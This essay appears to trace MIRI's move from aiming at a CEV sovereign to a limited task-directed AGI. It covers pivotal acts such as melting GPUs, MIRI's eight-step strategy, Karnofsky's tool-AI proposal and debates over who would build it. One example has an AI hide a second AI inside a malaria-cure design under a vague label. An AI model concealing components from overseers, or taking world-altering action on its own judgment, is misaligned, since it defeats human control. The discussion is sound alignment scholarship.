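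An AI with good values might fail the strawberry problem, however. Nearly two people die every second, and a kind person with superhuman abilities would probably not copy a strawberry and then do nothing more. The test could therefore be harder than the problem humanity actually has to solve, and it might have no reasonable solution. This is a fair criticism of the strawberries as a literal research target. But an AI that intervenes unasked whenever it sees some good to do is a sovereign, and a project pursuing the second goal is trying to manage without one for now.

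### The pivotal act

Copying a strawberry would not save anyone, so the operators need to give the AGI a task that would. Yudkowsky called such a task a *pivotal act*. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers also describe it as "upsetting the gameboard", because it either secures a win or drastically improves the odds of one. They once called catastrophes "pivotal" too, but by late 2021 they had restricted the word to good events because they needed a term for winning moves.

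The most detailed example starts with a behaviorist genie. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them as fast computer simulations, with as little error as possible. The genie has to work this out without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then use the device to "upload" fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. At that rate the researchers get a century of thinking done in

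100 × 365 / 10,000 ≈ 3.7 days

and six months gives them about 5,000 years. They might still fail to solve alignment. But they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, and they would have practically unlimited time to check their work.

The operators could instead have a limited AGI prevent hostile superintelligences from arising anywhere, ideally only for a while and with acceptable collateral damage. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Designing or deploying nanotechnology counts as a decisive act if it gives the operators a direct way to do something else on the list. Enhancing human intelligence also counts if the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest people now.

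Neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, counts as a decisive act. Both would be valuable, but someone could still destroy the world with AI the following month. Making a billion dollars on the stock market doesn't count either. The money might pay for useful research, but that would be one contribution among many.

Yudkowsky thought the definition had to be strict because people who want funding are tempted to stretch it. Suppose a donor offers grants for AI safety and a researcher wants to write about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step is possible, but economic growth has many other causes. The uploads are different because they would not exist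 without the genie. The later post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes this argument to remind readers how narrow the term is.

The same point holds for a deck of cards in which red aces stand for good superintelligences, black aces stand for lethal ones, and we deal until an ace turns up. Adding a few ordinary cards, or dealing 1 percent more slowly, does not change the chance that the first ace is red. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, as the uploads might be. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

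Forty such cards would together raise the chance from 50 to 90 percent, as much as one spectacular card would. Arbital concedes that nobody would need the distinction if we could put solid numbers on each project's effect, but we usually can't. Without numbers, a search that accepts every indirect contribution tends to end with papers that academics would have written anyway. The strict definition is best understood as a rule about where to look first, and it may well undervalue small improvements.

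It also rules out some very safe machines. One example is an oracle that can output only proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A computer verifies each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. This oracle has hardly any way to cause harm, but nobody has found an obvious way to save the world with it. The hard part is finding a decisive act limited enough that an AI built to do it and little else would be much safer to build.

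Arbital's examples include two borderline cases: a gene therapy that would bring everyone up to an IQ of at least 120, and a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

### MIRI's eight-step chain

In a fundraising post that December, MIRI (2017) set out where a task-directed AGI would fit into a good future. The section, headed "Strategic background", starts from the outcome MIRI wanted. It asks for the likeliest way that outcome could come about, then for the likeliest way to get *that*, and continues until it reaches something people could do in 2017. In outline, the chain runs as follows:

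1. Humanity works out the best long-run future, taking all sentient beings into account, and makes it happen. People can so far say very little with confidence about what that future looks like.
2. They therefore need a stable period in which to learn. Decision-makers might improve their judgment during it, and researchers might solve the full alignment problem for autonomous AGI.
3. Before that, someone has to end the *acute risk period*, the time during which some actor could soon destroy the world with AGI. While it lasts, everyone has to make decisions under time pressure.
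4. Ending it requires a technology that removes the danger. MIRI thought several future technologies might do, and did not name them.
5. The likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have task-directed AGI develop it. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger, and thought a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks would be enough.
6. Somebody then has to build a *minimal aligned AGI*, which has no more capability than it needs to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected alignment to be very hard and additional capabilities to make it considerably harder.
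7. Success would depend on who builds it and how well they understand it. The project needs a technological lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, along with strong security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. Its developers also need to know which problem each part of the system is solving and how the parts interact.
8. Developers can have that understanding only if they choose an approach to AGI that allows it. MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable afterward without delays of several years, so leading researchers have to steer toward suitable designs early.

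MIRI's research belonged to the last step. Its staff studied gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making, hoping to learn which kinds of AGI people could understand and align, and to share what they learned with leading developers. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions in step 7. One condition, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained in a comment under his post *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, was that the leaders would not object if the technical staff had to delete the code and abandon the project.

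Bensinger had written the post partly because at least two people had taken the eight steps for MIRI's organizational plan. MIRI was not trying to develop AGI, he wrote. The chain describes what the institute would be least surprised to see happen *if* things go well. The condition makes a large difference. Let G be a good long-run outcome and C the whole chain of events. Then

P(C and G) = P(C | G) · P(G)

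To illustrate with my own numbers (MIRI gave none), if good outcomes have a 10 percent chance and the chain accounts for 60 percent of them, the chance that the chain happens and ends well is 6 percent. MIRI also thought other routes were less likely to work but still deserved some of the world's resources.

The argument for building AGI at all depends heavily on steps 4 and 5, which are thinly defended. Step 4 assumes that ending the danger requires a new technology, so it leaves out a political agreement to stop. The institute's 2010 paper had similarly dismissed a treaty in one sentence. Step 5 depends on a forecast that AGI will arrive before alternatives such as a large enhancement of human intelligence. Someone who rejects either step could agree with MIRI that a stable period is needed and still not want anyone to build a task-directed AGI.

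### Why not settle the future at once?

MIRI wanted a stable period because it thought irreversible decisions made in a hurry would probably be catastrophic. It expected anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of the best possible future to make mistakes, either in choosing the idea or in carrying it out.

This argument also applies to CEV, even though CEV deliberately leaves open what the future should look like. That protects against a mistaken idea of the future, but the programmers still have to write the question into a machine that will act on it. If the nearest rival is six months behind, they have six months to get this right. An indirect goal doesn't help if the code meant to express it contains an error that the AI won't correct.

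The stable period also leaves a project free to pursue CEV later. If CEV turns out to be much easier than anyone thought, a project that has ended the acute risk period can go ahead almost at once and has lost very little. A project that starts with CEV and misjudges the difficulty may not get another chance. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a similar pause, the *long reflection*, before humanity makes permanent choices.

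Someone who expects CEV to be fairly easy will find this plan less appealing, because a world in which a few people hold a task-directed AGI while everyone else waits might be very unstable. The operators might be tempted to use the AGI for other purposes, and new ways of building AI might get around whatever they did to stop others from building it. This critic would rather have the theory of CEV ready before AGI arrives. The disagreement is mostly about how hard CEV is. If it takes decades of experience with working AGIs, humanity needs a way to survive until then, but if a few years of concentrated work would be enough, the waiting period might add more danger than it removes.

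### "Minimal aligned" and "minimally aligned"

At least two other readers misread "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with minimal capabilities, as "minimally aligned AGI". They thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible and then deploy immediately, or to build a weak system as a substitute for making it safe. MIRI added a correction to its post, quoting Bensinger, which said that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and *also* give it the bare minimum of capabilities.

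According to Bensinger, each extra capability that developers have to align adds some difficulty and more points of failure. He thought a good plan should still work, or at least fail safely, if the system turns out to be a lot smarter than its builders intended. When asked about a team that knows its AI will misbehave above a certain level of intelligence and keeps it well below that level, he replied that a team relying heavily on this for its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. He found it much more reassuring if an AI never searches for solutions to problems its operators don't want solved than if it searches and fails only because it lacks the hardware. Yudkowsky (2017) had already summarized this idea in *Limited AGI* as "don't run the search".

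The choice of pivotal act follows the same principle. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the AGIs that come right after it from destroying the world six months later. He meant the plan that requires the least dangerous *thinking* from the AI, which might not be the plan that looks least risky to an ordinary observer. For example, it may be dangerous for an AI to search every field it knows for ways to reach a goal. Arbital suggests limiting most searches to a single field, and requiring the AI to get permission for each wider search and have its operators check the results.

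A commenter under Bensinger's post wondered whether a minimal aligned AGI was the same machine as a task-directed AGI or a separate one that would come first. Steps 5 and 6 of the chain make more sense if the two are the same. In that case, "task-directed" describes how the machine takes orders and "minimal" describes how capable it is. The commenter also complained that MIRI had never explained why it moved from a one-step plan to a two-step plan.

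### CEV as the second AI

Yudkowsky had postponed CEV without giving it up. Arbital recommends that a project's first AI be a task-directed AGI, and suggests CEV as a target that everyone in the project might accept for their second. MIRI's chain mentions solving alignment for fully autonomous AGI as one possible use of the stable period, but it does not name CEV or commit humanity to building a sovereign.

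The two plans compare as follows:

| | CEV sovereign | Task-directed AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the long-term ends? | The AI, based on what it predicts humanity would want | Humans, once the acute risk period is over |
| How much power does the AI need? | Probably as much as it can gain by improving itself | Enough for a pivotal act |
| What must work the first time? | A definition of humanity's volition good enough to correct its own errors, and a goal that survives self-improvement | A powerful but bounded task, with no catastrophic side effects and a reliable stop |
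| What happens afterward? | The AI keeps acting, or replaces itself with whatever humanity would want | The AI stops; humans deliberate and may build a sovereign later |

Even with a task-directed AGI as the immediate goal, Yudkowsky advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, because people confront many of the important problems only when they imagine an AI acting on its own indefinitely. Someone who starts with a modest task may dismiss those problems too early. He wanted researchers to list all the problems for a sovereign and then check which ones became easier for a particular limited design.

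CEV's appeal as a fair procedure could also help people reach agreement before anyone built it, particularly while nobody knew what answer it would give. Arbital gives the example of Alice, Bob and Carol agreeing now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with a later AI. They could also set up checks and balances to keep Dennis and Evelyn working on CEV. Those checks would need to be strong, because after a successful pivotal act the pair might control the most powerful machine in the world.

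## When the goal changed, and whose plan it was

MIRI never announced that it had stopped aiming for a sovereign first. Yudkowsky described his earlier reversal, about whether a superintelligence would be moral by default, in a series of blog posts, but nobody at MIRI wrote a similar account of this change. To date it, we have to compare which goal each document assumes. The change probably has no single date, because an idea can circulate inside an organization for years before anyone does research on it or mentions it to donors.

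### Tool AI, 2012

Holden Karnofsky, a critic of the institute, was the first in this period to propose a two-step plan to it. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the institute. In May 2012, he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute (Karnofsky, 2012). He understood the institute to be developing a theory of how to give an unstoppable AGI a Friendly utility function. Whoever had the theory could build the AGI or pass the theory on to others.

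Karnofsky thought such an AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous, because its builders would be risking the world on a complex theory they had not tested. He put the chance of a disaster above 90 percent even if they had a formal argument that the AGI was Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked that argument.

His alternative was a *tool*. On his account, a tool and an agent can start with the same calculation. Each looks for

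A* = the action A that maximizes P, given the data D

where P is whatever the user wants more of. An agent then carries out A*. A tool displays A*, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well, and the user decides what to do. Google Maps works this way, and it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky believed that programmers could leave out the instruction to act in most designs. A tool with general intelligence could then help people work out how to build a Friendly AI, which would probably make the institute's earlier theory irrelevant.

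Yudkowsky replied that a tool sounds safe mainly because we describe it in English. To build one that can "show the user a plan," a programmer has to specify what makes one explanation better than another. In an example he took from a reader, someone asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports, with 99.999 percent reliability, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the tool's predictions were all accurate.

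He also doubted that a powerful tool could remain a simple calculator. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20. A tool that could beat them at such problems would have to do original research and write its own software, so building it would take much the same skills as building an agent.

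Yudkowsky was less committed to a sovereign in this reply than we might expect. He said it was something of a straw man to describe Friendly AI research as building an agent that implements CEV. He wanted specialists who could judge any proposal, and he mentioned, for example, an AI that takes a limited set of actions with human approval, which is close to a task-directed AGI. Muehlhauser likewise wrote that a self-improving AI that maximizes CEV was only one approach being considered.

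So the institute had not ruled out a limited AI in 2012. But neither man said he preferred one, or suggested using it to stop others from building a lethal AI. Without that use, a limited AI was one more design for specialists to evaluate and did not yet amount to a strategy.

### CEV "off to the side", October 2013

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers to argue about MIRI's strategy. The researchers were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoc in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

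Steinhardt thought that companies would have to learn how to give AIs complicated goals, because their customers would want it. In the edited transcript, published by MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky answered that he would move CEV off to the side if he saw a gradual commercial pathway to it. Then he corrected himself and said that it was "kind of already off to the side", because it was too difficult at the time. So CEV was not his immediate project, but he may still have expected the first AGI to implement it.

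When Amodei asked about ways to keep an AI close to human values, including regular feedback from people, Yudkowsky said he found it very plausible that a project would reach an interim state in which it basically knew what CEV looked like but did not trust itself to get it right on the first try. The project would then weaken its design and put humans in the loop. He said it should use whatever it could do in that state to get out of it, and should not go straight to optimizing the galaxy.

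This plan already contains most of the second goal, because a weaker AI under human supervision comes first and serves only to get humanity to a better position. But Yudkowsky did not say what leaving the interim state would involve, and he did not mention rival projects. The plan was also a fallback for a team that had nearly solved CEV, whereas a team building a task-directed AGI can leave CEV unsolved.

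He also still expected human supervision to end in a launch. In a mature theory of Friendly AI, people would check the system during development until a calculation showed that supervising it any longer was worse than pressing "the big green Run button". Under the second goal, humanity would first use a limited AI to end the acute risk period, then take its time to think before pressing that button.

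He was scathing about most limited machines. He thought an oracle without goals might be possible but would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. He compared asking for an AI that makes plans but isn't a sovereign to wanting it to be "both blue and not blue".

To explain the danger, Yudkowsky imagined people asking an AI to design a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria. The design contains the seed of a second, smaller AI. The first AI doesn't hide this component, but labels it a "malaria curing efficiency modulator" and gives an explanation that people find too hard to follow. Amodei replied that the operators could ask what would happen with and without each component, and that the two predictions would differ if that component was an AI. Yudkowsky granted that this might work, unless somebody had, as a separate safety measure, stopped the AI from looking more than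 a year ahead. He complained more generally that everyone proposed different restrictions, which contradicted one another.

Yudkowsky used the term "sovereign" here while dismissing the alternatives to one, even though Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did not come out until 2014. Muehlhauser told the meeting that he was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft, so MIRI knew of Bostrom's categories months before the public did. The book may have influenced Yudkowsky later, but knowing its vocabulary was not enough to change his mind.

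Karnofsky also argued that people should leave the hardest philosophical problems until they had better AI to help with them. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky objected that AI might develop too fast to allow this, and that an AI able to help might not be safe. Four years later, MIRI also recommended postponing those problems until limited AI had helped to secure the time. It answered Yudkowsky's objection by proposing to use the AI to end the danger before using it to think about them. There is no direct evidence that Karnofsky persuaded Yudkowsky, and the pivotal act, which distinguishes their plans, was not Karnofsky's idea.

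### From "genie" to "task", 2014 to 2016

MIRI's technical research agenda of December 2014 does not help much in dating the change. Its title refers to aligning superintelligence with human interests, which suits a sovereign that acts for everyone. But its main topics included decision theory and *logical uncertainty*, the problem of reasoning about mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. Both matter for any very capable AI, whether it is a sovereign or performs a limited task, so researchers could have continued with the agenda unchanged after MIRI changed its mind about what to build first.

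Yudkowsky's Arbital page on genies is the earliest detailed account of a limited AI as something to aim for. The page is usually dated to June 9, 2015, based on an AI-written timeline that cites metadata from an archived copy of Arbital. The timeline was posted in the comments under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). The date is plausible, but relying heavily on the exact day would be unwise.

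An early version in the page's revision history describes a genie as an AI that follows a series of human orders and relies mainly on humans to find short-term strategies that lead to long-term value. It adds that a genie need not be a limited AI, because an agent could be a genie just by following orders. In later versions, Yudkowsky changed the name to "task-based AGI" and limited each order to something the AI could accomplish with bounded effort and resources. This limit excluded some orders that the original genie could have been given, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

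In the early version, Yudkowsky hoped that genies would reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", but he worried that the reduction might be an illusion. A later version dropped that worry and kept only the danger that operators might misuse the machine. He may have become more confident or just been tidying the page. Either way, he had suggested that a safe sovereign might be impossibly hard in practice before he settled on the word "task".

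In July 2016 MIRI published a second research agenda, on how to keep the behavior of increasingly intelligent machine learning systems aligned with the interests of their *operators*. The difference between operators' interests and "human interests" could be important, because an AI meant to serve all of humanity needs something like CEV to determine what humanity wants, while one meant to serve its operators needs to understand and carry out what those people intend.

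One word is limited evidence, though. That September, in a fundraising post, MIRI (2016) still described the general problem as aligning AI systems with "our values". The same post gives better evidence that priorities had shifted, because it reports that MIRI would split its research time about evenly between the new agenda and the older one. This is probably the earliest point at which we can say the second goal was shaping much of the research, although the new agenda's problems were also worth studying for other reasons.

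### The plan reaches the donors

The fundraiser began on September 16, 2016, and in the post MIRI sketched how things might go in its more optimistic scenarios. In the short and medium term, researchers would agree on what the problems were, develop tools for them and begin to cooperate to discourage a race. In the long term, projects equipped with AI would prevent major accidents and misuse. MIRI took the idea of such projects from a 2015 proposal by Daniel Dewey. They would need to solve only "a weak version of the alignment problem", for systems just capable enough to do that job. Solving the "full" problem, for highly autonomous AI, could wait for the *very* long term, when humanity could take the time to check every detail.

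This is the two-step plan, written about fifteen months before the December 2017 post that readers usually cite for it. MIRI presented it cautiously, calling the sketch vague and saying that its long-term plans depended on how AI developed. It gave priority to research that would also help in less optimistic scenarios. In the 2017 post, MIRI added the argument for the plan. It named the limited system, explained why the acute risk period had to end first, and presented the chain as the most likely route to a good future.

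The change is therefore best dated in stages. Yudkowsky had the outline of a two-step plan by October 2013 and was writing in detail about the plan's limited AI by about 2015. MIRI was probably doing research with that AI in mind by mid-2016, told its donors about the plan that September, and defended it at length in December 2017.

Later recollections fit this reasonably well. In the discussion under Dai's post, Eli Tyre recalled an intentional switch "around 2016", though he wasn't sure of the date. He remembered the old aim as a sovereign that would optimize for CEV, and the new one as a minimal, corrigible AI for science and engineering that would stabilize the world. Another participant, who had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015, remembered already thinking then about a minimal AGI that could shut down AI research. He considered the sovereign a good test case for thought experiments.

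Tyre's date fits the time when the new goal became MIRI's settled strategy, but it is too late for Yudkowsky's first steps toward that goal. Tyre's phrase "intentional switch" also suggests that somebody made a decision at a particular moment, and no public document from the period records one.

### What MIRI left unexplained

Issa Rice, whose website hosts a timeline of the institute's history, was the commenter who had asked Bensinger whether a minimal aligned AGI would come before a task-directed one. If so, the plan had grown from one step to three, and Rice did not see why it should have three steps rather than two or four. He noted that Wei Dai had already pointed out that MIRI had not explained even the move from one step to two.

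The complaint is fair but needs some qualification, because Arbital explains why a task-directed AGI might be easier to build safely, and the 2017 post explains why a stable period should come before any permanent choice. These sources show what MIRI thought the second goal had in its favor, but not what had changed since 2004. A reason for preferring a plan explains a change of mind only if the reason is new or has become much stronger, and Yudkowsky already believed in 2004, as he did in 2017, that the problem was hard and that mistakes would be fatal.

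The lack of an explanation also left people with outdated ideas about the goal. In 2022 a reader who knew MIRI's work well enough to discuss logical induction and decision theory wrote that he would have said the core of its strategy was still something like CEV. Bensinger replied by quoting the 2017 chain almost in full. He expected humanity to build something vaguely like CEV eventually, but would not say that MIRI's research was about it at all. Three years later, a commenter on Dai's post asked whether MIRI had always wanted a task AI or had switched to one early on.

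Two confused readers are too few to show how common the mistake was. But both had followed the subject closely, and the two-step plan had been public for more than five years by the time of the first exchange.

### Who was supposed to build it?

If takeoff is fast and local, whoever builds the first AGI may determine what happens to everyone else, so it matters whether MIRI meant to build it or only to help whoever did.

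There is fairly strong evidence that MIRI expected to play the central part in creating the sovereign. It listed creating a Friendly AI as its purpose on its tax forms until 2006. In June 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI in particular, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. At the October meeting, Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, and he summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it". He wanted a community of people who would do the research themselves, and was less interested in one that would influence somebody else.

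He allowed that the builder did not have to be MIRI, but a functional equivalent would have needed a level of concern he thought was far beyond that of any existing AI project. In practice, he would have trusted only MIRI or a new group very much like it.

Muehlhauser had other reasons for the same research, and they did not depend on MIRI ever building an AGI. He told the meeting that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a Friendly AI. One was how much extra work it would take to get from an AGI to a Friendly one. He also expected technical work to attract more gifted people than strategy did.

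By the time of the second goal, MIRI described a smaller role for itself. In 2016, with seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million, MIRI said its role was to help with parts of the problem that suited neither industry nor ordinary academic groups. After the 2017 post, Bensinger said that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. These statements are not conclusive, because organizations have reasons to play down such an ambition, but they are consistent with MIRI's small staff and its plan to share results with leading developers.

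The question came up again in 2025, when Dai, who had argued since 2004 against the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI, initially described its aim around 2013 as building one "to take over the world in service of reducing x-risks" (risks to humanity's existence). Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and the strategy he had seen was to make technical progress on alignment, build up a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly.

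Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, pointed to the Arbital pages on task-directed AGI and pivotal acts. She recalled discussions there about acts such as melting all GPUs. When she once suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, her colleagues told her that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. In her view, MIRI was at least encouraging other people to consider taking over the world with an aligned AI. She did not claim to know how far MIRI meant to do this itself.

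Habryka thought trying to take over the world was very different from telling people who are going to build a very powerful AI anyway what they should do with it. He did the latter all the time. He conceded that he understood much less about the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential by default, and he could not rule out a plan to build such a system then. He thought it fairly unlikely, and he objected mainly to people stating it as common knowledge.

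Taylor then found Muehlhauser's sentence from 2013. Dai changed his wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI" and remarked that it now took hard-to-find evidence to establish something everybody on LessWrong had known twelve years earlier.

Much of this disagreement comes from people remembering different years. Dai was mostly talking about the sovereign and the years up to 2013. Habryka's decade began around 2015, when Yudkowsky was already writing about task-directed AGI. Each can be right about the years he knew best. The record supports Dai's revised wording for the sovereign, as long as "MIRI's plan" can include having some equivalent group build it. The record does not show that MIRI planned to build a task-directed AGI itself. Dai suspects that a modified version of the old ambition lasted well beyond 2013, but he did not try to establish how long.

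He also guessed that people at MIRI wanted different things, and that Yudkowsky was both the most influential person there and the most eager to help build a world-altering AI. If so, someone could have spent years among MIRI's researchers without hearing much about that ambition.

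## First explanation: less of human value has to be specified

An AI that cures cancer and then stops needs an adequate description of a cure, one that rules out killing the patients and other bad side effects, but it doesn't need a description of a good civilization. Arbital gives this as one reason a task-directed AGI might be easier to build safely than a sovereign. The cure would still be difficult to describe correctly, but its description might be simpler than a description of everything that matters.

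The argument assumes that the operators can find a task that is both valuable and pivotal. Curing cancer is only an illustration, because it is not a pivotal act.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The builders would not have to write the whole description of human values by hand, because an AI could learn much of it from people. How much it has to learn depends on what it is for. Paul Christiano distinguished two extremes in his essay on the Arbital wiki, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*.

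An *ambitious* value learner learns what you want in the very long run. If you died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing your goals without you. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization we would have wanted. It might spend months or years doing things you would never have thought of, because it had worked out that they served your real goals better.

A *narrow* value learner learns what you are trying to do at the moment, such as get an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fix a bug without creating new ones. It may correct mistakes that you would recognize as mistakes, but it doesn't pursue a completely different goal for the sake of your distant future.

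Christiano thought the ambitious version was very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubted that there is always a single fact about what they want. The AI would also have to extend their preferences to unfamiliar questions, such as which kinds of creatures we should care about and how to value lives that may or may not come into existence (population ethics). He did not know how to solve this problem even with unlimited computing power. A narrow learner can avoid most of it. Where someone's preferences are confused, the learner only has to do about as well as a person would.

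One worry about settling for the narrow version is that a sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than we can, and eventually we will want to use them. Christiano replied that a narrow learner could still pursue goals that almost any user has, such as staying in control of their AI systems and understanding better what they want. He said it could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, without knowing what conclusions they should reach. He admitted that nobody yet understood well how much this would achieve. MIRI's plan needs less from narrow learning, because the AI only has to get humanity to a stable period in which people can work on the ambitious questions themselves.

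### What drops out and what remains

CEV is on the ambitious side and a task-directed AGI is on the narrow side. The table shows what the builders of each would have to settle before switching it on.

| Question | CEV sovereign | Task-directed AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes count? | The builders must draw a line | Drops out of the design: the AI takes orders from its operators |
| How should the AI extrapolate those wishes? | It needs a definition of knowing more, hearing more arguments and understanding oneself better | Drops out |
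| How should it combine wishes that conflict? | It needs a rule that is fair and hard to exploit | Drops out |
| What about future people, animals and other minds? | The procedure must be able to reach a good answer | Mostly drops out, though the AI must avoid harming such minds or creating them by accident |
| What counts as doing the job? | Remains, for whatever humanity turns out to want | Remains, for one task at a time |
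| What counts as harm along the way? | Remains | Remains, perhaps in a cruder form |
| When should the AI ask a human? | Matters mainly during development | Remains, and matters throughout |

The top half of the table contains most of the philosophy, and a task-directed AGI avoids nearly all of it. But CEV doesn't require a complete description of human values either, so a fair comparison is between describing a task and describing CEV's procedure for finding those values.

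Even so, the procedure is complicated. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioral economics have found circular preferences like this. Arbital lists several reasonable ways to help such a person. The AI could find out what they would pick from all three at once, or which topping they would enjoy most. It could predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. These methods can give different answers, and a sovereign needs a way to choose between them for all human preferences, not just pizza toppings. A task-directed AGI that is asked for a mushroom pizza can make one without settling that question.

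### Do side effects bring human values back?

The argument is weakest in the row about harm. An AI that has to avoid harmful side effects needs to know what counts as harm, and that depends on nearly everything people care about.

Yudkowsky had himself made much the same point in an earlier essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, where he imagined a device that brings about whatever future its user describes. The user wants to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device could do this by blowing the building up. The device steers away from futures in which the user is upset enough to press its Regret Button, but a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it, so the outcome is excellent by the device's standards. Yudkowsky concluded that with this kind of genie, "No wish is safe." The wish seems safe to us because it would never occur to us to blow up the building.

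The operators of a task-directed AGI can reject a harmful plan before it is carried out, but only if they notice the harm. Arbital's *Value-laden* explains why the AI may be unable to point it out. If a cancer cure raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 percent, that probably doesn't matter much, but it matters a lot if the cure raises serotonin by 5 percent and the patient's emotions change significantly. An AI that understood biology perfectly could predict both changes without knowing which one we would mind. "Important side effect" is a *value-laden* category, which means an AI can't reliably identify what belongs in it without a lot of information about human goals.

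Yudkowsky's answer was to avoid asking the AI to identify the important side effects. It should keep *all* side effects to a minimum and check the remaining ones with its operators. This sounds like a bigger demand, but it may be much easier to describe. A particular book of 500,000 letters, in an alphabet of 26, takes up to

500,000 × log₂ 26 ≈ 2.35 million bits

to specify, whereas "every possible book of that length" takes one short phrase. In the same way, "any change" could be a simpler category than "any change that people care about", even though it contains more.

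The idea works because an AI can leave something alone without knowing why we value it. Let x₁, x₂, … be the state of the world before the AI acts, and x₁′, x₂′, … the state afterward. If nothing that our values depend on has changed, then

U(x₁′, x₂′, …) = U(x₁, x₂, …)

whatever the function U may be. An AI that leaves the world as it found it has therefore respected all 245 of the drives in Yudkowsky's simplified picture of human motivation, without having learned any of them.

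But an AI that does something useful can't leave everything as it found it. A cure for cancer changes many things in a patient's body, and a pivotal act changes the world's strategic situation. The AI might have thousands of remaining effects to report, too many for its operators to read about with equal care. The two hormones in the example both rose by 5 percent, so sorting the effects by size would not help. Sorting them by importance would require the knowledge of human values that the AI was meant to do without. The operators could supply a list of things to watch for, but then they would have to think of everything important in advance.

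Some task descriptions also contain value-laden categories. In the plan to upload researchers and run them at high speed, for example, the AI needs a standard for what counts as a good enough simulation of a brain. The standard can't be identical behavior, because a brain is almost certainly chaotic, and even an excellent copy would soon diverge from the original. The operators want a copy whose thinking is about as valuable as the original's, without epilepsy or psychosis. Again, it may be simpler to give the AI a broad set of properties to preserve, one that includes all the properties that matter and many that don't.

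"Person" is another such category. If programmers train an AI on examples that label Alice and Bob as people and rocks and shoes as non-people, it may well classify a cryonically frozen brain as a non-person, since by most simple physical measures the brain is more like a rock than like Alice. Most of us would still want the AI to be careful with it. More data about brains won't necessarily correct the mistake, because our reason for being careful comes from our values.

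The objection refutes the claim that a task-directed AGI could do without human values entirely, but it is weaker against the claim that such an AGI needs *fewer* of them. The operators need to recognize the harms that one plan might cause. Unlike CEV's programmers, they can choose a task partly because it involves few difficult categories.

### Christiano's act-based agents

Christiano was not convinced that minimizing side effects was easier than learning what people regard as harm. He didn't think an AI could carry out instructions well unless it could make good predictions about the person giving them. And if it could make those predictions, he saw little reason for it to keep asking that person.

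Christiano favored *act-based agents*, which choose each action according to the user's short-term preferences. On Arbital, he described three kinds. One takes the action the user would most approve of, another the action the user would tell it to take, and the third the action the user would prefer it to take. None of them needs a theory of the good future, so they are narrow too. He acknowledged that they have only as much foresight as their users, who would have to roughly match their machines intellectually. He hoped that people could keep up by using AI assistants and by spending days on decisions that an AI makes in seconds.

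His main argument was that an AI with small mistakes in its understanding of human preferences would come to correct them. He pictured the correct understanding of what people want as the center of a wide crater. An AI that landed anywhere in the crater would at least understand that it should ask the user what to do and not manipulate them, and this would eventually bring it to the center.

This is why Christiano thought the pseudo-genie, which usually predicts its users' instructions and only occasionally asks for them, would be nearly as safe as a genie that always asks. He claimed that it fails only through a bad prediction or a fault in the original genie. He also argued, more strongly, that if the users behave sensibly, the prediction would have to be *obviously and badly* wrong to cause a catastrophe. He set aside one exception, in which the AI thinks it is in a simulation where a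 hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user. Ordinary mistakes would make the AI do things that weren't quite what people wanted, which is regrettable but very different from intelligently pursuing alien goals.

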